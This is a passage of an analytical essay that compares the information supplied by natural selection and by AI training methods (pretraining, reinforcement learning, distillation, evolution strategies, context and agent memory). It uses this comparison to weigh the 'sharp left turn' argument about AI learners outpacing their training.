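Pope's answer, in a comment on Mowshowitz's essay, is an argument from conditional probability. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Soares's hypothesis is that learners in general tend to make sudden leaps in ability. Pope thinks the human leap was almost certain even without such a tendency, because evolution had been discarding so much learning. If the leap was nearly certain either way, observing it gives no reason to accept or reject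 Soares's hypothesis.

The reasoning is valid, but "almost certain" is a strong claim. Suppose the human leap had a probability of 90% under Soares's hypothesis and only 30% under Pope's account. Observing the leap would then triple the odds of Soares's hypothesis relative to Pope's account. Other animals and the long delay before farming both suggest that discarded learning does not make a leap almost certain. Adding open-ended culture to the starting conditions makes the leap much more likely, but the human case is then still evidence about how easily open-ended culture arises, though only slight evidence because it is a single example. Mowshowitz is right that the evidence isn't zero, and Pope is right that it is much weaker than a simple analogy suggests.

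### What selection can correct

The difference in speed also limits how well selection can correct what people learn to do and to want. Suppose a new custom spreads within one generation and reduces the number of children people have. Selection will favor alleles that make people less receptive to it, but even an allele with a 1% advantage needs about 460 generations to rise from 1% to 50% of the gene pool. If specifying the correction takes 10 bits, selection needs 34 generations at Kimura's rate, and by then the custom may have disappeared or changed.

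Selection also acts on very little information. The number of children a couple has provides only a few bits, and it doesn't show which of their thousands of habits affected it.

A faster selection rate would solve only part of the problem. At 600 bits per generation, selection could easily specify a 10-bit correction, but the correction would still arrive after the people who learned the custom had finished having children. Pope points out that evolution does not intervene while an animal is learning the wrong thing. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses the term *slack* for the gap in time, information and causation between what a learner does and the feedback that could correct it. It cites a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in which an intelligent designer called Ev replaces evolution, sets up the first humans and then goes away for 100,000 years. No information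 from Ev would reach people during that absence, however much Ev could supply.

Selection can influence learning as it happens by building the drives that guide it. Someone who eats three meals a day for 70 years eats about 77,000 meals, and hunger and taste affect what the person learns from each one. The genes that help build those drives don't have to supply new bits for every meal. A few bits that make bitter things unpleasant can steer a lifetime of learning about food, wherever the person grows up. The bandwidth ratio therefore understates selection's control over learning, because it counts the bits that selection adds and not how often a brain uses them.

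Drives track fitness only indirectly. Sexual desire reliably led to children until contraception separated the two within a few generations. A liking for sugar was useful when sugar was scarce. Pope objects to describing people as creatures that evolution trained in one environment and released into another, because each person learns afresh from modern surroundings under inherited drives. On this view, it is unsurprising that modern people behave differently from their ancestors. Mowshowitz accepts Pope's account but is not reassured by it, because it makes a learner's values depend heavily on the details of its training.

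Other animals' brains also learn much faster than their genes change, yet Kulveit observes that evolution has kept their behavior mostly in line with reproduction. A high ratio is therefore not enough to make behavior drift away from fitness. In a stable environment, selection has thousands of generations to adjust a drive until the behavior that animals learn under it usually serves reproduction. But culture changes the environment faster than selection can readjust the drives.

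Even in people, learning has only partly drifted away from serving reproduction. About 8 billion humans are alive, compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so judged by population, human learning has served reproduction very well so far. In many rich countries, however, people now have too few children to replace themselves.

Fitness also acts on culture directly. Mowshowitz gives the example of monastic forms of religion, which limited their own size because their members had no children. He thinks this check worked better when culture changed slowly, and that fast change now leaves far more people in cultures that are bad at reproducing. But customs can also spread by recruitment. A monastery that attracts enough newcomers can last for centuries without births, so even strong selection among customs need not favor those that lead to more children.

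## How much information training writes into an AI model's weights

For AI models, the outer loop is training, and its feedback usually carries much more information than a count of surviving offspring. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. Later stages often reward the model for doing tasks well. Pretraining and the later stages supply very different numbers of bits, so each needs its own estimate.

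### How gradient training works

Training repeats four steps. First, the model predicts the next token. Given "The capital of France is", for example, it might give "Paris" a probability of 25%. Second, the training program measures the error as −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "Paris", the error is 2 bits. Third, the program works backward through the network to compute the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly. Fourth, it moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

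If one weight has a slope of 0.2 bits per unit and another has a slope of −0.5, a step size of 0.01 lowers the first weight by 0.002 and raises the second by 0.005. Together, these changes lower the error by about 0.003 bits. All the other weights change at the same time. In practice, each update averages the slopes over many thousands or millions of tokens.

Natural selection has nothing like the third step, because it has only one score per individual to work with, the number of offspring. In a model with n weights, a small change to all of them at once changes the score like this:

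change in score ≈ slope₁ × step₁ + slope₂ × step₂ + … + slopeₙ × stepₙ

A walker in fog who goes one step east and one step north, and ends up 3 meters higher, has learned only the sum of two slopes. The ground might rise 3 meters per step to the east and be level to the north, or rise 10 meters to the east and fall 7 to the north. A second trial in another direction would reveal both slopes. A model with n weights has one slope for each weight, and finding them all from scores alone takes n such trials, whereas the gradient gives all of them at once.

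Computing the gradient also takes relatively little arithmetic. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, working backward takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction. Gradient training therefore takes about three times as much as prediction alone. For a model with 8 billion weights, finding the same slopes by changing one weight at a time would take 8 billion extra predictions.

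The program calculates those 8 billion slopes from the text and the model's current weights, so together they can't contain more information about the world than the text does. In the example, the word "Paris" supplied 2 bits, and the gradient showed how to adjust each weight to store some of that information.

### Measuring capacity with random data

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random sequences to find out how many bits a model's weights can hold (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). Random data have no patterns to discover, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, so each token contained 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits.

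bits memorized = bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data with the trained model's help

If the trained model is nearly certain of every token in a sequence, encoding the sequence takes almost no bits, and the model has memorized nearly all 704 bits. If it still gives each token a chance of 1 in 2,048, it has memorized none of them.

The number of memorized bits rose as the datasets grew and then leveled off, and Morris and colleagues took the plateau as the model's capacity. One model with 6.9 million weights stored about 25 million bits, as much as 36,000 sequences contain. Across the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. A model's file size, like a brain's synapse count, therefore greatly overstates how much it has learned.

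Other measurements are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes experiments in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each artificial fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing model, and found at least 2 bits per parameter in one case. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) estimates 0.5 to 1. In nearly all these studies, capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights, but estimates of how much each weight holds vary sevenfold.

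Some of the disagreement probably comes from how long the models were trained. Morris and colleagues trained theirs for a million updates of 2,048 sequences each. In their largest dataset, of 8 million sequences, each sequence came up about 256 times, yet the model memorized only about half as much as it did from smaller datasets. Most passages appear far fewer times in pretraining. However, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* finds that a model that has memorized some sequences memorizes new ones more efficiently, so the rate early in training may not predict the later rate well.

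### What pretraining can store

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their strongest models, so this estimate uses an older open model. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token, measured by the bits needed to encode the text with a model that learns as it reads. At that rate, the model's training text contained about 1.5 × 10¹³ bits.

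| Bits per parameter | Capacity of 8 billion weights | Share of the text's information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 × 10⁹ bits (0.5 GB) | 1 part in 3,750 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits (2 GB) | 1 part in 940 |
| 3.6 | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits (3.6 GB) | 1 part in 520 |

The highest capacity is close to the 3 × 10¹⁰ bits that Zheng and Meister give as the most a person could learn in a century. Larger models can store a larger share of their training text. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would have the capacity to store between 1/60 and 1/8 of the information in that text.

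All these figures are upper limits on how much information the weights retain. How much of that capacity pretraining fills is uncertain, but Morris and colleagues found that what the weights store changes as the amount of training text grows. On small collections of real text, their models memorized individual passages. Once the text held more information than the weights could, the models memorized less of each passage and got better at predicting unseen text. With enough training text, a model given the first 32 tokens of a passage was no more likely to complete it word for word if the passage came from its training data. The few exact completions therefore came from general knowledge of how text continues, just as a model that can do arithmetic can answer a sum that wasn't in its training data.

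General knowledge also explains why training saves far more bits in encoding the text than the weights contain. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 131,072 would need 17 bits to encode each one, while a trained model needs about 1. Over 15 trillion tokens, training saves about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, more than 8,000 times what the weights could hold at 3.6 bits per weight. A rule of grammar takes up space in the weights only once but saves bits in millions of sentences, so adding up the savings would count the same knowledge many times.

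Dividing capacity by the number of updates gives a rate to compare with selection's. If each update averages over 10 million tokens, the Llama model needs 1.5 million updates. At 0.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, it can retain at most about 2,700 to 19,000 bits per update. Human genetic data suggest that selection has retained at most a few bits per generation, and even the theoretical limit of Hledík and colleagues was 600 bits. Pretraining is therefore a much faster outer loop per update, and each update takes seconds, while a human generation takes decades.

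### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning provides much less information than pretraining, which it usually follows. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a program or another model scores the result. Each attempt is called an *episode* and may run to thousands of tokens. In the simplest case, the score is only pass or fail.

A pass that everyone expected provides little information, and a surprising one provides a lot. If the model succeeds with probability p, a success provides −log₂(p) bits and a failure −log₂(1 − p). The average per episode is:

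bits per episode = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, a success provides about 10 bits, but the model needs about 1,000 attempts to get one, so the average information per attempt is low. The average is equally low at a success rate of 99.9%, because only the rare failures provide much information. It peaks at one bit per attempt, when success and failure are equally likely.

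Common training methods have the model attempt the same problem several times and compare each attempt's score with the average. If the model makes 32 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, all of them fail 97% of the time. When that happens, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Thinking Machines Lab shows why a bigger model doesn't get more information from the reward. The usual methods, called policy-gradient methods, make the tokens of a successful attempt more likely and those of a failed one less likely. Each update is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction has one component for every weight, but it depends only on what the model wrote and on its current weights. The reward affects only the number, which measures how much better or worse than expected the attempt went, so the update can't contain more information about the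 reward than that number does. A reward with 16 possible levels could supply up to 4 bits per episode, regardless of the length of the answer or the size of the model.

The lab tested whether storing so little information requires many weights. It trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. In one version, the researchers let all the weights change. In another, they froze those weights and trained only a LoRA adapter, with as few as 3 million weights, and it did just as well. When they instead trained adapters on large sets of worked examples, the small ones fell behind as they reached their capacity. These results fit the estimate of one bit per episode but don't confirm it, since 3 million weights can hold several million bits, far more than 320,000.

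The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 5.3 million episodes of reinforcement learning. If each episode supplied at most one bit, the model received at most 5.3 million bits from this training, less than half of what Mollica and Piantadosi estimate a person learns in acquiring English.

Yet reinforcement learning often improves a model greatly within a few hundred updates, and sometimes within ten. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the low bit count and argues that the bits are unusually well targeted. Most of what pretraining teaches about the next token is irrelevant to solving a particular kind of problem, whereas a pass or fail result depends only on whether the model solved it. This is the same distinction between retained and useful information. Reinforcement learning depends on pretraining because a few million bits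 can steer a model that can already do mathematics toward correct solutions, but could not teach it language from scratch. A model that never succeeds also gets no bits at all.

Training a model to imitate its own successful answers, token by token, works less well than reinforcement learning, although every token provides feedback. This is weaker evidence against the bit count than the essay takes it to be, because the model wrote those tokens itself. They contain nothing new about the task except that the answer passed, which is still at most one bit.

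### Feedback on every token

A teacher model can supply more information than a reward based only on the final result. In Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 article *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model writes an answer and a stronger model grades each token by how likely it would have been to write the same token. The article compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won, whereas this kind of distillation is like having a coach grade every move. The information per episode can then grow with the length of the answer instead of staying near one bit.

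To measure the benefit, the lab first used reinforcement learning to improve a model with 8 billion weights at mathematics. It then trained a fresh copy of the original model, using the improved one as the teacher. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for the original training. This took 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because the copy could learn from shorter answers and smaller batches. In another run, the copy came close to the teacher's level after 5,120 graded attempts at a single problem.

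Alibaba's Qwen3 team got a similar result in a larger test. On a set of competition mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 55% to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

These gains are large, but much smaller than the thousandfold increase in feedback one might expect from grading thousands of tokens. Teacher and student probably agree on most tokens, and a grade adds little when it confirms what the student would have done anyway. The comparison also leaves out the training needed to find the teacher's strategy. In the lab's experiment, reinforcement learning had already found that strategy, one pass or fail at a time, before distillation copied it to the student.

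### Selection with billions of weights

Evolution strategies resemble natural selection more closely than any other method researchers now use on large models. The program makes several copies of a model and adds different random noise to the weights of each. It scores the copies on a set of tasks. Then, without computing a gradient, it changes the original by a weighted average of the noise, moving toward the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in those that scored below.

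In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method to tune all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per update. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The hillside argument suggests that the method should fail for models with billions of weights, since each copy yields one score. Earlier work seemed to support that argument, because it used 10,000 or more copies per update for models with at most a few million weights.

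| Model | Accuracy before tuning | Best result with reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than a fifth as many attempted problems to match reinforcement learning. The smallest model started at a success rate of 0.1%, where a pass or fail provides about a hundredth of a bit of information, and reinforcement learning hardly improved it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights directly can produce copies of the model that succeed more often, which later updates can build on.

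Other comparisons are closer. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 72.1% for plain evolution strategies, 73.3% for GRPO (a common form of reinforcement learning) and 73.5% for its own improved version of evolution strategies. Evolution strategies are competitive, but the wide margins in the table may be specific to that task.

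*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) explains how so few copies can be enough. For most of a training run, all 30 copies did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. In ordinary selection, where the parent competes with its offspring and only the best survive, progress would have stopped.

With billions of weights, the random changes are all almost exactly the same length, and a change of that length damages a well-tuned model by a similar amount in nearly every direction. This shared damage cancels out when the program compares the copies, and the remaining differences show in which directions the score slopes upward. Smaller changes did less damage and sometimes produced better copies, but training made less progress because random variation in the scores hid the differences between directions.

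Averaging does the rest. The uphill parts of the 30 changes reinforce each other, while the irrelevant parts mostly cancel. Mostly is still a long way from completely. If an update moves a 7-billion-weight model one unit uphill, Dailey and colleagues calculate that it also moves it this far sideways:

√(7 billion ÷ 30) ≈ 15,000 units

The hillside argument was only partly right. Thirty scores can't reveal 7 billion slopes, but a good update doesn't need all of them. Shrinking the sideways movement to the size of the uphill movement would take about 7 billion copies, but pretrained models tolerate a lot of sideways movement, and in these experiments each update's improvement stopped growing at about 30 copies. The model improved less when the researchers followed only the best copy's direction, scaled down to the usual step size. A sexual population benefits similarly from pooling alleles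 from many survivors through recombination instead of copying only the best one.

The bit count is still low. Dailey and colleagues scored each copy on 800 problems. If every answer is either right or wrong, a score has 801 possible values and contains at most 9.6 bits. The 30 scores supply at most 290 bits per update, or about 145,000 over 500 updates. That is less than half the maximum for the mathematics experiment with LoRA, and both runs produced large improvements.

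These results contradict the idea that selection must be slow because it has only scores to work with. Much of natural selection's slowness has causes that evolution strategies avoid. A copy of a model doesn't take years to mature, and every copy in these experiments faced the same problems, so chance events like lightning strikes or famines didn't distort the scores. The program also has access to the exact noise it added to each copy. But all these runs began with models that had already learned a lot through gradient training, so they test whether selection can redirect a capable learner, which may require few bits.

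Training a language model from scratch with evolution strategies is much harder than adjusting an existing one. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small language model entirely this way, using up to 1,048,576 copies of the model per update. Its final error was 3.40 bits per character, slightly better than the 3.58 of a gradient-trained model of similar dimensions, although the two models had different designs and the gradient method was basic. The run with the most copies took about 180 times as much processor time as the gradient training. Neither model came close to the 1 bit per character that a human reader of English achieves. At 290 bits per update, evolution strategies would need about 100 million updates, each with 24,000 attempted problems, to supply the 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits that the 8-billion-weight model can hold.

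## What AI systems learn after training, and whether it lasts

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so most of what it learns after training has to be stored elsewhere. It can go into the context, which is the text and other input the model can use during one run. An agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps, can also save notes and read them in a later run. Less often, developers train the weights again after release. Together, these ways of learning make up the inner loop in AI.

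| Route | What is stored | How much | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Text of up to about a million tokens | 1–4 million bits | Until the run ends or the text drops out |
| Saved notes | Text files | No fixed limit, but only what fits in the context is usable at once | Until someone deletes or rewrites them |
| Weight updates | Changed or added weights | About 6 million bits for a small adapter | Until later training overwrites them |

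### Learning within a context

If someone invents a card game and types out the rules, a good model can play it at once, with no change to its weights. As the model reads, it computes two lists of numbers for each token at each layer, a key and a value, and stores them in a working memory called the KV cache. To predict the next token, it compares its current position with the stored keys and draws on the values whose keys match best.

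Nobody is sure how this produces learning. Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, described one relevant experiment to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). A model received pairs of numbers that lay on a straight line and then had to complete a new pair. Its weights showed similarities to training by gradient descent, so a model may run a small version of that process as it reads.

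Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) mentions context limits of 1 million tokens for Google's Gemini 2.5 and 10 million for Meta's Llama 4. Llama 4's limit would hold the entire code of NumPy, a popular mathematics library. But long contexts slow models down. One processor serving an 8-billion-weight model to many users can generate about 10,000 tokens per second if each user has 1,024 tokens of context, but only 130 if each has 128,000. This slowdown gives developers a reason to discard context.

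A model can lose much of what it has learned during a task when its earlier reasoning is discarded. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar games by exploring. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. According to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the older messages instead. The score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. The weights were the same in both cases, so the gain came from letting the model keep what it had already worked out.

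A model doesn't always learn the information in its context. *CL-bench* (2026) gives models expert-written material containing knowledge absent from their training, such as new rules or procedures, and then sets tasks that depend on it. The best model in the original test, GPT-5.1, which is now old, solved 23.7% of the tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that the material stated 72% of the tasks' requirements outright and that only 0.4% were impossible to derive, so the models had access to the information but did not use it properly. The contexts averaged 10,400 tokens, well within the limits of current models, and twelve methods for searching, reorganizing or checking the material helped little.

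### Why the size of the cache is misleading

Patel compared how much a model stores per token in its weights and in its cache. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the weights store:

70 billion × 16 ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.07 bits per token

When the same model reads a token in its context, the cache grows by 320 kilobytes. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, shows where that figure comes from:

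2 (a key and a value) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

The model holds 2.6 million bits for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much as its weights store per token of training data. Patel wondered whether this explains why models seem most intelligent when they learn in context. Karpathy partly agreed. He called what a model remembers from training a "hazy recollection" and compared the context to a person's working memory.

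However, the 35 million is based on storage space, and the cache takes up far more space than its information requires. The model calculates the cache from the text, so anyone with the text and the weights could rebuild it. Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, proves that the cache contains no information beyond what is in the tokens, and puts the limit for fluent English at 3.3 to 4.3 bits per token. The earlier estimate for training text was lower, about 1 bit, because it assumed a model that predicts the text better.

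The same sentence also takes up very different amounts of space in different models:

| Model | Cache per token |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 819,200 bytes |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 327,680 bytes |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 131,072 bytes |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69,120 bytes |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 65,536 bytes |

The 13-billion-weight model stores twelve times as much for a sentence as Qwen3.6 because its design shares fewer of the stored numbers. The difference doesn't mean it learns that much more. *Minima-KV* (2026), which gives the Qwen figure, also halves that figure by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16. Hazy Research goes further and trains a much smaller cache to stand in for a long document.

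Patel's figure for the weights also needs correcting, because experiments with random data suggest that a weight holds only 0.5 to 3.6 bits. At that capacity, the Llama model retains 0.002 to 0.017 bits per training token, while a token in the context supplies 1 to 4.3 bits. The context therefore still supplies more information per token, but by a factor of 60 to 1,800 rather than 35 million.

Part of Patel's idea still holds after this correction. Karpathy pointed out that a model answers questions about a book better when the relevant chapter is in its context than when it relies on its training. The model has access to the exact words in its context, whereas training on trillions of tokens blurs most passages together.

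### A million tokens against a trillion weights

A context holds more information per token, but training involves vastly more tokens. The result again depends on whether one compares bytes or bits:

| Model and measure | Context of 1 million tokens | Weights | Weights ÷ context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights, storage space | 328 GB | 140 GB | 0.4 |
| The same model, information | 1–4.3 million bits | 35–250 billion bits | 8,000–250,000 |
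| A model with a trillion weights, information | 1–4.3 million bits | 0.5–3.6 trillion bits | 120,000–3.6 million |

The information figures for both the context and the model are upper limits. The context looks larger than the model that reads it in the first row, but the other two rows show that it is tiny.

By Landauer's and Kimura's estimates, one person remembers about ten times as much information as natural selection has added to the genome since the Cambrian, so most of what a person knows comes from learning within a lifetime (the inner loop). A language model, by contrast, gets nearly all its knowledge from training (the outer loop), and its context adds at most about a hundred-thousandth as much.

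The gap also nearly disappears if one compares rates, as the bandwidth ratio does. Suppose training updates a trillion-weight model 3 million times, using 10 million tokens for each update. The weights then retain at most 170,000 to 1.2 million bits per update. Dividing the context's 1 to 4.3 million bits by this amount gives a ratio between 0.8 and 26. The most likely range for brains and natural selection was 4 million to 20 billion.

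Patel raised the possible objection that evolution mostly provides a way of learning, while pretraining also provides knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, and that too much stored knowledge may even hold models back. He would like to remove that knowledge and keep only a "cognitive core" that can solve problems. Such a model would look more like a newborn brain. But even with a billion weights, it could hold about 100 to 3,600 times as much information as a million-token context, so shrinking the weights would not by itself reverse the ratio.

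### Notes that outlast a run

An agent can keep what it learns by writing it down. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes coding agents that repair programs, get feedback, and turn the feedback into a "skill", a set of instructions in ordinary language. They save the skill and read it when a similar problem comes up. A skill of 1,000 tokens contains roughly 1,000 to 4,300 bits. Because the skill is plain text, a newer model can read the same file, so the skill can outlast the model that wrote it.

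Deciding what to save is the hard part. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares several memory methods in agents that play unfamiliar games repeatedly. The simplest forgets everything when an episode ends. Another puts the complete record of earlier episodes into the context and drops the oldest when space runs out. Agent Workflow Memory saves only procedures extracted from successful attempts. The complete record is accurate but quickly fills the context. Short procedures take up less space, but their quality depends on the lessons the model drew.

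Models often draw the wrong lesson or apply a correct one where it doesn't fit. In the coding agent example, a rule learned from errors at list boundaries can end up in the instructions for a sorting task. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) cites other 2026 studies on memories that become faulty as models keep rewriting them, and on saved skills that cause new failures. In the earlier model of human culture, these errors correspond to a higher loss per generation, which lowers the plateau.

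The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) measures whether AI agents accumulate experience in realistic office work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks covering 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next, which requires what it learned earlier. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

A system with a 75% chance of passing each level it reached would finish about 24% of the tasks and clear about 46% of the levels, which almost exactly matches the actual scores. So the totals show no sign that the system got steadily better or worse at later levels. It may still have learned a great deal if those levels were harder and its experience offset the added difficulty. Testing this would require comparing the same system with and without its memory.

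Researchers disagree about how much notes can achieve. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that ordinary work gives agents enough feedback to learn from while their weights stay frozen. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also favors leaving the weights alone, but concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve over long deployments. Both can be right, since an agent may learn from each week's work but lose or misapply much of it over a year.

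### Changing the weights after release

Changing the weights avoids the limit on context, because the model no longer has to read what it has learned. The weights also have enough capacity. At 2 bits per weight, an adapter with 3 million weights could hold about 6 million bits, somewhat more than a million-token context holds, and developers can train many adapters or change the whole model.

It is hard to add knowledge to a trained model without damaging what it already knows, because the same weights support many abilities and a change that improves one can weaken another. Researchers call the extreme case catastrophic forgetting. Developers also have to retest an updated model before releasing it. For these reasons, they usually collect data and train a new version instead of letting each copy change as it works.

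Some systems do update their weights while working on a single problem. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a method from January 2026 that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used to speed up a small graphics-processor program that performs one step of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The resulting program was over 15% better than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task thought its strategy resembled that of the best human programmers but was better executed.

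This shows that learning after release can produce something new, at least when the computer can measure success by timing a program. The lasting result is mainly the program, which anyone can copy. A faster program doesn't show whether the updated weights would help with other problems.

### One reward after a million tokens

Some AI training resembles evolution more closely. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, an agent may read and write a million tokens before it gets a single pass-or-fail reward. If each token contains one new bit, the agent takes in a million bits and the reward supplies at most one, a ratio of at least a million. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the reward supplies 0.011 bits on average and the ratio rises to about 90 million, well within the range estimated for brains.

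A model's context disappears when the episode ends, much as a person's memories do at death. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether very long chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, put AI back in the situation Pope had ruled out.

Two adjustments reduce the ratio. First, the agent writes much of the text itself, and text it derives from what it already has adds no new information about the world. If a tenth of the tokens come from outside, the million becomes 100,000. Second, an update combines many episodes, just as a generation of selection combines many lives. With 1,024 episodes per update, the rewards supply up to 1,024 bits. One episode therefore takes in only about 1,000 times as much information as the rewards contribute to the update, or 100 times if a tenth of its text comes from outside.

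Another commenter pointed out a more basic difference, that training can use the contents of an episode and evolution cannot. If an agent discovers after hours of searching that a program needs an unusual setting, it can write that setting into its solution. If the solution passes, training makes the tokens that specify the setting more likely next time. A person who makes the same discovery doesn't pass any of it on to their children genetically. The next episode also starts from a model that already knows a great deal, while each child starts almost from scratch.

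### If every copy's findings were kept

The inner loop is much larger if one counts all copies of AI systems together. The research group Epoch AI estimated an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist, assuming that they run on cheap models (summarized in Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026).

Suppose that each of 2 billion agents takes in a million bits a day. Most of this will be useless, private or already known to other agents, so suppose that only one part in 10,000 is worth keeping, the same fraction that Pope assumed for human culture:

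2 billion × 1 million ÷ 10,000 = 2 × 10¹¹ bits per day

At that rate, the pooled findings would fill the weights of a trillion-weight model in 2.5 to 18 days. If pretraining takes 90 days, they would arrive 5 to 36 times as fast as pretraining can store information. With 2 million agents instead of 2 billion, they would arrive more slowly than pretraining can store it. The result depends heavily on the number of agents and on how much their experience overlaps, which nobody has measured.

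Pooling could also work better for AI than for people. Each child has to learn its parents' culture from scratch, and in André and Baumard's models the time this takes eventually stops culture from growing. But once a developer has trained a finding into the weights, every new copy of the model has it immediately. Saved notes don't have this advantage, since each agent has to use part of its context to read them.

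This would be the closest counterpart to the start of human culture, because a lot of learning that used to disappear would begin to accumulate. It would still need a reliable way to choose which findings to keep, and the problems with memory files suggest this is hard even for one agent.

### Why Pope expects no repeat

Pope argues that an AI developer could repeat the human case only by doing several unwise things together: building an inner learner whose goals don't refer to human values, giving it billions of times more optimization power than the outer loop, and letting it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company using landmines as hubcaps. Its cars would explode, but other companies could learn nothing about their own designs from that.

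He thinks developers would avoid such a split even if they cared only about capability, because it wastes computation. His evidence comes from meta-learning, in which an outer loop trains a system to learn new tasks quickly. In one well-known method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, the inner loop trains on a task, and the outer loop then adjusts the starting weights so that the next round of training works better. The inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* later showed that removing almost all of the inner loop, and in some versions all of it, left performance about the same, because most of that performance came from the starting weights.

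Large language models follow the same pattern. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and then did one large training run. Pope doubts that the preliminary tuning used as much computation in total as the final run.

One objection is that developers also throw away learning, because they train each new model from scratch. Pope responds that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If the factor is ten, all earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11% of the newest model's computation, so even reusing all their learning perfectly would help only a little. If the factor is three, the total is 50%, which would be worth having but is far less than a billionfold gain.

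Pope's argument is convincing for pretraining, where the gradient gives the outer loop rich information about every token, but it is weaker for long tasks. When the only available signal is whether a day's work succeeded, developers will accept a long inner loop and little information per episode because they have nothing better. A million-token episode is still only about a thousandth as long as the 1.2 billion brain updates that Pope counts in a generation, but the trend toward longer tasks is in the direction he thought no sensible developer would go.

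Pope also allows that AI could advance very fast for other reasons. AI systems might speed up AI research or seek out training data that gives them new abilities. He expects both to be more gradual than the rise of human culture, since neither would suddenly release a huge reserve of unused learning. He also thinks people could study the risks in existing systems first.

### Autonomous learning

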